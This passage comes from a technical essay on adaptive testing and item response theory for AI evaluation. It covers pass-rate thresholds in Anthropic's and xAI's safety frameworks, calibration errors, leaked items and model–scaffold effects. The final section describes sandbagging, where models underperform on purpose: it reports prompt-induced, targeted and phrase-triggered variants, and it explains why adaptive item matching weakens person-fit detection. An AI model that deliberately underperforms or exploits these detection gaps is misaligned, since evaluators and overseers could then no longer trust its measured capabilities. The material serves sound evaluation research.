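In the last example, every item had the same difficulty as the cut, whatever the model's ability, so the raw pass rate is meaningful again. A model at the cut passes half of the items, a stronger model passes more than half, and a weaker one passes less than half. Of the three models at the start of this section, the one with an ability of 1 would pass 24 percent of these items, the one at 2.15 50 percent, and the one at 3 70 percent.

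The 80 percent threshold has become a 50 percent threshold on harder items. This is valid here because the choice of items no longer depends on the model, and only the length of the test adapts. With four-option questions, the threshold would be 62.5 percent, because a model at the cutoff ability would also guess some answers correctly.

Classification tests can choose items at the cut or at the current ability estimate. The usual advice is to use the cut for the sequential probability ratio test and the current estimate for a confidence-interval rule like the one in the NCLEX. With Rasch items, the choice makes little difference to the number of items needed. In a sequential test of a model one logit above the cut, an item matched to the model's ability gives on average 98 percent as much evidence as an item at the cut. Under the confidence-interval rule, the test classifies the same model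 after 16 matched items or 20 items at the cut.

The better reason to choose items at the cut is that outsiders can check the result. Every model can face the same items, and a reader can count the passes. But the bank needs many items of nearly the same difficulty, and the test gives little information about how far a very strong or very weak model is from the cut. Reusing one small set of items also makes leaks more damaging. An evaluator who wants both a verdict and a good ability estimate should match items to each model's ability and compare the estimate with the cut ability.

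### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies tying safeguards to what their models can do. Few of the thresholds in these policies are pass rates. The clearest numerical examples come from Anthropic and xAI, which both set these thresholds on fixed sets of tasks or questions.

#### Anthropic's half of the tasks

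Anthropic (2023) included a pass-rate threshold in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One sign that a model needed ASL-3, a higher level of protection, was passing at least 50 percent of a set of tasks related to operating and spreading autonomously. The policy listed five placeholder tasks, including breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server and adding a feature to a widely used programming library. Each was meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

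A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, so a model could reach the 50 percent threshold with a much lower success rate per try. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only 6.7 percent of them has an even chance of passing a task. On Rasch's scale, such a model's ability is 2.6 logits below the difficulty of a single try. Anthropic chose this rule because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded one time in ten, and it wanted an early warning.

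With five tasks, the model had to pass at least three to set off the alarm. A model with a 50 percent chance of passing each task would set it off half the time. With an 80 percent chance on each task, it would do so 94 percent of the time, and with a 20 percent chance, 6 percent of the time. Five tasks can therefore distinguish between models only if their chances of passing are very different.

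This threshold resembles a test with items at the cut. The tasks all come from one band of difficulty, defined by the time they take an expert, so passing half of them marks a particular level of ability. It would no longer do so if adaptive software gave stronger models longer tasks. The policy did allow a cruder kind of adaptation, in which evaluators might start with simple multiple-choice questions and go on to more thorough tests only if the model did well. This doesn't change what the threshold means, as long as the final tasks are the same for every model.

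Anthropic (2026) says in its public history of the policy that it had replaced the placeholder tasks by October 2024, and that the new tests were a stronger measure of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Keeping the same range of expert time helps, but two tasks that take people equally long can still differ in difficulty for a model. Calibrating the old and new tasks on one scale would have shown whether a 50 percent pass rate still meant the same ability.

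The rule also appeared in the model card for Claude 3, according to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance. IAPS objects that such a boundary is hard to express as a level of risk to society. Translating the boundary into a cut ability would keep its meaning the same from test to test, but it would not answer that objection, because someone would still have to argue that this level of ability is the dangerous one.

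#### xAI's one in twenty and one in two

xAI (2025) set two numerical limits in its risk management framework of August 2025. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI (2025) kept both limits in the version of December 2025.

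Both limits concern unwanted behaviour instead of capability, so the "ability" on the scale would be a tendency to answer restricted queries or to lie. Adaptive selection would cause the same problem here. On MASK, for example, the software would select situations where the model lies about half the time. With 40 such situations, any model would stay under the limit in about 44 percent of runs, whether it lies often or rarely on the full benchmark.

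For restricted queries, the software would look for requests that the model answers about half the time. If it found enough of them, even a model that answers 1 percent of the full benchmark would appear to far exceed the limit. If the model refused nearly everything, the software would find no matched queries, and its estimate would depend on the curve's shape, as in the 5 percent example. If refusing counts as a pass, the limit becomes a 95 percent threshold and the same problem occurs at the top of the scale. Random sampling from the benchmark is the better way to check this limit. An adaptive run could still be useful for finding the kinds of request on which the model's refusals are least reliable.

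Critics have questioned the thresholds themselves. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI played down the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 on the grounds that it was a coding model, although the framework made no exception for such models. The post also points out that xAI did not say whether the model met the 1 in 20 threshold, and calls both thresholds "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that xAI tied neither threshold to a specific threat or safeguard. These complaints are reasonable and apply however xAI samples the questions.

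The 30 June 2026 version of xAI's framework (xAI, 2026) no longer gives numerical rates in the parts that describe how the company assesses and accepts risks, where one would expect them. Those parts use risk tiers, safety margins and overall judgment. xAI's model cards still report rates. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, gives the share of harmful queries that the model answered on the company's own refusal dataset and concludes that the model refuses almost all of them in chat.

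#### Thresholds in words

Most other thresholds describe what a model could do or help someone do. The Future of Life Institute compared framework versions dated between April and September 2025 and found mainly qualitative thresholds in those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It noted exceptions for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose thresholds for AI research were more quantitative but were not pass rates.

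Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, follows this pattern. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI that can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

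| Framework | Threshold | Set it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | At least 50% of tasks, with one success in ten tries enough for a pass | Five placeholder tasks |
| xAI, August and December 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Internal biology and chemistry benchmark |
| xAI, August and December 2025 | Dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases | MASK |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk tiers and judgment, without a numerical rate | None named |
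| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities described in words, and a doubled pace of AI progress | None named |

Adaptive testing doesn't invalidate a threshold defined without a pass rate, but the test alone can't show whether a model has crossed it. Someone has to decide which results would show that a model can, for instance, significantly help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its earlier thresholds for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise made a judgment that the model has capabilities relating to known chemical and biological weapons, but not to novel ones.

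Developers still use numeric thresholds in individual tests, below the level of the framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used "rule-in" and "rule-out" thresholds, scores that would count for or against a capability, in its biological tests. Anthropic used a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified to check whether the model could do software tasks of two to eight hours. If a developer switched such a test to adaptive selection and kept the old cut-off score, the comparison in the system card would be meaningless, even though nothing in the framework had changed.

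A developer could avoid this by calibrating the old subset and the new item bank together, then publishing the cut ability for each cut-off score. Rule-in and rule-out scores would become two cut abilities, which could also serve as the two abilities in a sequential test. If a model's estimated ability fell between them, the developer would need the further evidence that a qualitative judgment already requires, such as expert red-teaming or trials with human users.

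## Errors that a pass rate near one half can hide

An adaptive test selects items based on earlier passes and failures, whatever caused them. If a faulty grading script marks some right answers wrong, the software gives the model easier items until its pass rate returns to about one half. The pass rate then looks normal, but the ability estimate is too low.

With Rasch items, a short calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose the script loses a share s of the model's answers, on easy and hard items alike. The model's chance of passing an item is then (1 − s)F, where F is the chance under Rasch's formula. The run settles at the difficulty where (1 − s)F is one half, which makes F equal to 0.5/(1 − s). Converting F to log-odds gives the distance between the model's real ability and its estimate:

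error in ability = −ln(1 − 2s)

If the model has instead memorised a share s of the items and passes them regardless of difficulty, the error is the same size in the other direction.

| Share of items affected | Final pass rate | Estimate if the script loses answers | Estimate if the model memorised items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 50% | 0.22 logits too low | 0.22 logits too high |
| 20% | about 50% | 0.51 logits too low | 0.51 logits too high |
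| 30% | about 50% | 0.92 logits too low | 0.92 logits too high |
| 40% | about 50% | 1.61 logits too low | 1.61 logits too high |

Once the share reaches one half, no choice of items can bring the pass rate back to 50 percent, so the fault is visible in the raw rate. Smaller faults show up only in other evidence, such as the log, the item bank or the model's results elsewhere.

### Calibrating many items on few models

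Mistakes in the item bank are just as hard to see. If the bank lists every item as half a logit harder than it is, the software still selects items that the model passes half the time, and the estimate comes out half a logit too high.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how often calibration goes wrong with few models and many items in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and spreads of ability from six language-model benchmarks, simulated answers under three common item response models, and tried to recover the true values with four fitting methods (marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network). Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the methods that could handle them gave unreliable item values and rankings when there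 were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with a large benchmark and few models may therefore have no dependable method.

Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well, a finding that Bulut (2026) cites in *Model or Scaffold?*. The SafetyBench trial in which adaptive selection did badly had only 19. Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that any evaluator can run: simulate answers from the fitted model, fit the model again to those answers, and see whether the original values come back. Bulut did this with 160 simulated leaderboards of 27 to 54 agents each, and the recovered task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. His statistical model gives every task the same discrimination, so a small set of agents may be enough to estimate difficulties even when it is too small to estimate discriminations.

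Counting models can also overstate the amount of independent data. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated all 14,042 MMLU questions on 1,000 models, but these came from a handful of families, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Related models tend to pass and fail the same questions, so the 1,000 models provide far less information than 1,000 independent test-takers would.

### Why the best-looking items disappoint

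Software that always picks the item with the highest calculated information tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated, so the standard error it reports is too small.

*Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) describes a simulated bank of 100 items that were truly identical, but whose estimated parameters differed by small calibration errors. Choosing the ten items that looked most informative gave a test whose calculated information was 20 percent too high, so its calculated standard error was about 9 percent too small. Because the items were identical, all of the apparent gain came from calibration error.

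Adaptive tests tend to select items that calibration errors make look better than they are, which psychometricians call capitalization on chance. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem*, simulated this with banks of 197 and 788 four-option items, calibrated on 500 to 2,000 people. The adaptive test overstated its precision by up to 40 percent over broad ranges of ability. The problem was worse with smaller calibration samples and with banks that were larger relative to the test, because a larger bank offers more overestimates to choose from. They also describe an earlier simulation in which the software used items more often if fewer people had answered them during calibration, because the items with the least data had the largest errors and so looked the best.

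The problem should be worse for language-model item banks, which are large and calibrated on small samples. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the items that had seemed most discriminating on a second group of models, the items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. On matched items the standard error is inversely proportional to discrimination, so the true standard errors would be about 3.6 and 2.6 times the calculated ones. Part of the cause is that when an item happens to split the models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination estimate has no finite best value. The researchers added a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the parameter that sets an item's difficulty, which would reduce those factors to about 1.5 and 1.3.

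Several other remedies exist:

- The software can match items on difficulty alone. Olea and colleagues report that this gave nearly unbiased estimates of precision in an earlier comparison, though it needs more items when discriminations really do differ.
- Testers can calibrate the bank twice on separate groups, using one set of values to choose items and the other to score them. van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, propose a related kind of cross-validation.
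- The software can start with nearly random items and give information more weight as the run goes on.
- Testers can subtract a margin from each item's information, with the largest deductions for the items that look best. Veldkamp and Verschoor tried this and found that it mattered less than they had expected.

For most language-model banks, priors together with difficulty matching seem the sensible default, at least until hundreds of varied models have answered the items.

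Having plenty of data doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, Benton (2021) took 159 British school exams, each taken by at least 5,000 students, and cut each one to half its marks in five ways. He judged the shortened tests by their calculated reliability and by how well they predicted the same students' results in other exams. He expressed both measures as the length of a test of randomly chosen questions that would do equally well.

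| Half-length test | Worth, by calculated reliability | Worth, by prediction of other exams |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, using discriminations | 81% of full length | 69% |
| Fixed, using discriminations | 71% | 66% |
| Adaptive, Rasch | 65% | 62% |
| Fixed, Rasch | 59% | 60% |
| Random items | 51% | 50% |

The adaptive test that used discriminations was still the best of the five, but it lost much of its apparent advantage. When Benton repeated the exercise with simulated answers that followed the formula exactly, the two measures agreed much more closely, so the gap between them came from small departures from the formula in real answers. Standard checks of fit had found almost nothing wrong. An evaluator of language models can follow Benton by measuring how well a short run predicts results on a separate benchmark of the same capability.

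### Models beyond the bank

A frontier model can be more capable than every model in the calibration data and still pass about half of its items. In the 166 agent runs that Bulut analysed, 27 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were never solved. If a new agent reached those 27 tasks and solved about half, its pass rate on them would be near 50 percent, but the tasks would have no reliable difficulty estimates because no earlier agent had solved them.

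The ability estimate for such a model is a lower limit. To detect this, the evaluator can check whether some earlier models passed the items near the estimate and others failed them. Human exams can have the same shortage of items. In *Feasibility of applying computerized adaptive testing*, a trial of an adaptive medical exam in Korea, the strongest and weakest students reached the 50-item maximum because the bank had too few items at their level. A run that reaches its maximum length is therefore another warning sign, whatever its pass rate.

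Adding the new model's answers and refitting helps a little, but one model's answers aren't enough to rank 27 tasks by difficulty. Testers need harder items that some current models pass, and several models near the top to calibrate those items.

### Leaked items

Exam boards guard against leaks by limiting how often each item appears. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes one way to do this, the Sympson-Hetter method, in which the software gives a selected item only with a certain probability. Testers set that probability to keep any item's use from exceeding a ceiling.

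Limiting how often the software uses each item protects private item banks, but a language model usually encounters leaked items in its training data. The limit doesn't help if a benchmark is public, because the model may have already seen every item. Adaptive selection also hides the problem, since the software gives harder items after a run of memorised passes, which can bring the pass rate back toward one half.

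To check for leaked items, testers can mix private or freshly written items into the bank and estimate the model's ability separately from the public items and the added ones in the same run. If a fifth of the public items have leaked, the two estimates should differ by about half a logit. Detecting that difference reliably takes a few hundred matched items of each kind, though a few dozen of each may be enough for a larger leak.

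### Several abilities in one estimate

Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in debugging and −2 in writing new code, and a test draws equally on both. At difficulty 0, the model passes 88 percent of the debugging items and 12 percent of the code-writing items, or half overall. The software therefore keeps choosing items near that difficulty and reports an ability of 0, which describes neither skill. Separate pass rates for each topic would reveal the problem if each topic had enough items.

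A single scale can be misleading for safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models separately on each of their eight benchmarks, then looked for fewer underlying abilities that could explain the results. One explained 47 percent of the variation, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but cautioned that they could firmly conclude only that there are at least two.

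Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlation with the other two was between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses everything would do well on the first two and badly on the third. When the researchers averaged the three, 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96 without changing any item.

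In the trial at Meta, too, treating performance as a single ability made short adaptive tests worse than tests with randomly chosen items. Evaluators should check which skills rise and fall together before putting them on one scale, and put the others on separate scales.

#### Model and scaffold

An agent's ability depends on both its language model and its scaffold. To separate their effects, Bulut treated each agent's ability as the sum of a model part, a scaffold part and a part specific to the combination of the two. Bulut fitted this equation to public results from two benchmarks.

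| Results used | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is the least trustworthy because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The second row includes only models and scaffolds that appeared in several combinations, but its estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range for the model's share of 54 to 93 percent.

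An agent's ability depends mostly on its model, but the particular combination of model and scaffold can matter too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 percent, with one company's scaffold, while GPT-4o solved 26 percent with that scaffold and 38 to 39 percent with two others. A reader who treats an agent's ability as the model's could therefore be badly wrong about a particular case. Running every new model in the same reference scaffold makes models comparable. On Terminal-Bench, the models' contributions to ability, estimated from other scaffolds, had a correlation of 0.95 with abilities in the reference scaffold.

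With 25 tasks, adaptive testing predicted an agent's full SWE-bench pass rate with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.8 for random tasks scored by ability and 7.0 for the raw pass rate on random tasks. But the standard error covers only chance variation from the items. When Bulut predicted a run from other runs with the same model and scaffold labels, the 95 percent ranges contained the true ability only 58 percent of the time. Scaffold versions, retry limits and ordinary variation between runs probably account for the remaining uncertainty.

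He also found two runs whose task files didn't match their reported scores. One agent's reported score was 69.6 percent, but its file marked every task unsolved. Including the two files would have raised the estimated variation between pairs more than fivefold. Anyone calibrating on public results should first check that the total in each task file matches the reported score.

### Accidents in the first few items

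A single result moves the ability estimate furthest early in a run, so a timeout, a refusal or an unreadable answer causes the most error then. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that able students who made early mistakes in an adaptive test could still have estimates considerably too low after 45 items. Weak students who began with lucky guesses ended up with much less error.

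The formula has a guessing floor to allow for lucky passes but nothing to allow for careless mistakes, so a careless mistake counts as much stronger evidence about ability than a lucky pass. Take a four-option item with a discrimination of 2. A student 3 logits above its difficulty fails it about once in 500 attempts, while a student at its difficulty fails 37.5 percent of the time, so a careless mistake makes the lower ability about 200 times as likely as the higher one. A student 3 logits below its difficulty passes about 25 percent of the time by guessing, compared with 62.5 percent for a student at its difficulty, so a lucky pass makes the higher ability only 2.5 times as likely as the lower one.

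Early timeouts can leave the ability estimate too low while the pass rate looks ordinary. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 starts at 0 on Rasch items, with a bell-curve prior whose standard deviation is 1 logit. Timeouts make it fail the first three items, and its estimate, the most probable ability, falls to −1.0. It then passes five easy items in a row. Its pass rate is now 5 of 8, or 63 percent, but its estimate has only climbed back to 0. That is 2 logits too low, partly because of the prior. A better sign of trouble is an estimate that drops and then rises steadily until the test ends. Rulison and Loken say this pattern may mean that the true ability is higher than the final estimate.

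They recommend a less restrictive prior and a four-parameter model, whose fourth parameter caps the chance of passing slightly below 100 percent. With a cap of 98 percent, the mistake above favours the lower ability by a factor of about 18 instead of 200, so later passes can outweigh it sooner. The four-parameter model did slightly better than starting with less discriminating items.

Estimating a ceiling for each item takes more data than most AI evaluators have. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it and found no benefit on any of their eight benchmarks. An evaluator could instead use the measured rate of technical failures to set one ceiling for all items.

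Evaluators of AI have an advantage over exam boards because they can usually tell from the log whether an answer was wrong or missing. If an item timed out, they can rerun it before the software updates the ability estimate. But the difficulties in the item bank must be calibrated under the same rule. SWE-bench counts a task as unsolved if the agent never attempted it or produced no patch, so difficulties calibrated on its results partly reflect missing answers. Timeouts do belong in the score if the evaluator wants to know how reliably an agent works in practice.

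### Models that hold back

A model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, may be impossible to detect from its answers alone. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 passes each item as often as an honest model with an ability of 0 would, so that its answers to any set of items have the same probabilities as the honest model's. A check that uses only those answers will flag both models equally often, so its detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate. On an adaptive test, the model will get easier items than suit its real ability, pass about half of them and receive an ability estimate near 0.

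Most sandbagging is probably less perfect than that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested three ways to detect it in an August 2026 study.

#### The safety-benchmark study

The study's eight benchmarks had 5,255 items. The researchers dropped items that every model answered alike and items without usable answers, which left 5,067. They calibrated the 2PL with the priors described above.

For the short tests, they repeatedly calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-test rankings. The advantage soon faded as items were added. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

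Sandbagging was induced with a prompt saying that the model was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. This made the models look safer than usual on HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a pass. The "uniform" version applied to every item, the "targeted" version only to the model's weakest category of harm, and the "triggered" version only when a certain phrase appeared.

The first check was person-fit, which measures how well a model's pattern of answers matches its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones fits badly. The person-fit statistic, l_z, sums the log probabilities of the observed answers, subtracts their expected total at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation of the sum. The researchers set the cut-off so that it flagged 10 percent of 171 models running without such prompts. The second check compared a 40-item ability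 estimate with the model's earlier one.

| Sandbagging | Flagged by person-fit | Typical shift in ability | Flagged by either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted or triggered | 90% or 97% | 0.24 to 0.35 logits | 94–97% |
| Uniform | 35% | 1.69 logits | 94–97% |

The ability check alone caught 84 percent of the uniform runs. The two checks therefore complement each other, but the ability check requires an earlier estimate from an honest run, which a new model doesn't have. The figures come from only about 30 runs of each type. Flagging a model when either check is positive would wrongly flag at least 10 percent of honest models, because the person-fit check alone flags that many. If 2 percent of models were sandbagging and the checks caught 95 percent of them, at least five out of six flagged models would be honest.

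The third check, a response fingerprint, compares answers item by item with stored ones to detect a changed model behind the same name. A 40-item ability test could separate all but 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark, and the answers within those 41 pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items. When the researchers collected 500 answers again from each of 16 online services, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items, when 2 percent would have been normal. Fingerprints require the same items each time, so an evaluator who tests adaptively would have to add a fixed set.

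All the sandbagging in the study was induced by prompts. In their post about the study, the researchers say that models trained to vary their behaviour would probably be harder to catch, and that future models will need a new calibration. They ran person-fit on a fixed set of 196 items and on a 100-item sample from it, but do not report testing it on adaptively chosen items.

#### Why matched items weaken person-fit

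Results are likely to be worse in an adaptive run. The table gives the logarithm of the probability of each answer, which l_z adds up.

| Chance of passing | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 88% | −0.13 | −2.13 |
| 73% | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Failing an easy item is very surprising, but on a perfectly matched item a pass and a failure are equally surprising. If every item is perfectly matched, all patterns of answers therefore give the same total surprise. The standard deviation of that total is zero, so l_z is undefined. Real runs still provide a little evidence of unusual answer patterns, because the early items don't match and later ones match only roughly.

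*Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* found that odd answer patterns were more common in a conventional test than in one that adapted in stages. This may be a real advantage of adapting, but odd patterns also have fewer chances to appear in a test with fewer mismatched items.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost evidence by adding items that are deliberately too easy. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 deliberately gives wrong answers to a random 30 percent of items. Its run settles at 1.08, about 0.92 logits too low, with a normal pass rate. If the evaluator adds ten items of difficulty −2, this model has a 65 percent chance of failing three or more of them, compared with less than 1 percent for a model that has an ability of 1.08 and tries on every item. A grading fault that loses 30 percent of answers would produce the same result, so the evaluator should read the failed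 answers before concluding that the model failed on purpose. This check won't catch a model that deliberately fails only the hard items. Detecting that requires evidence from outside the run, such as an earlier ability estimate.
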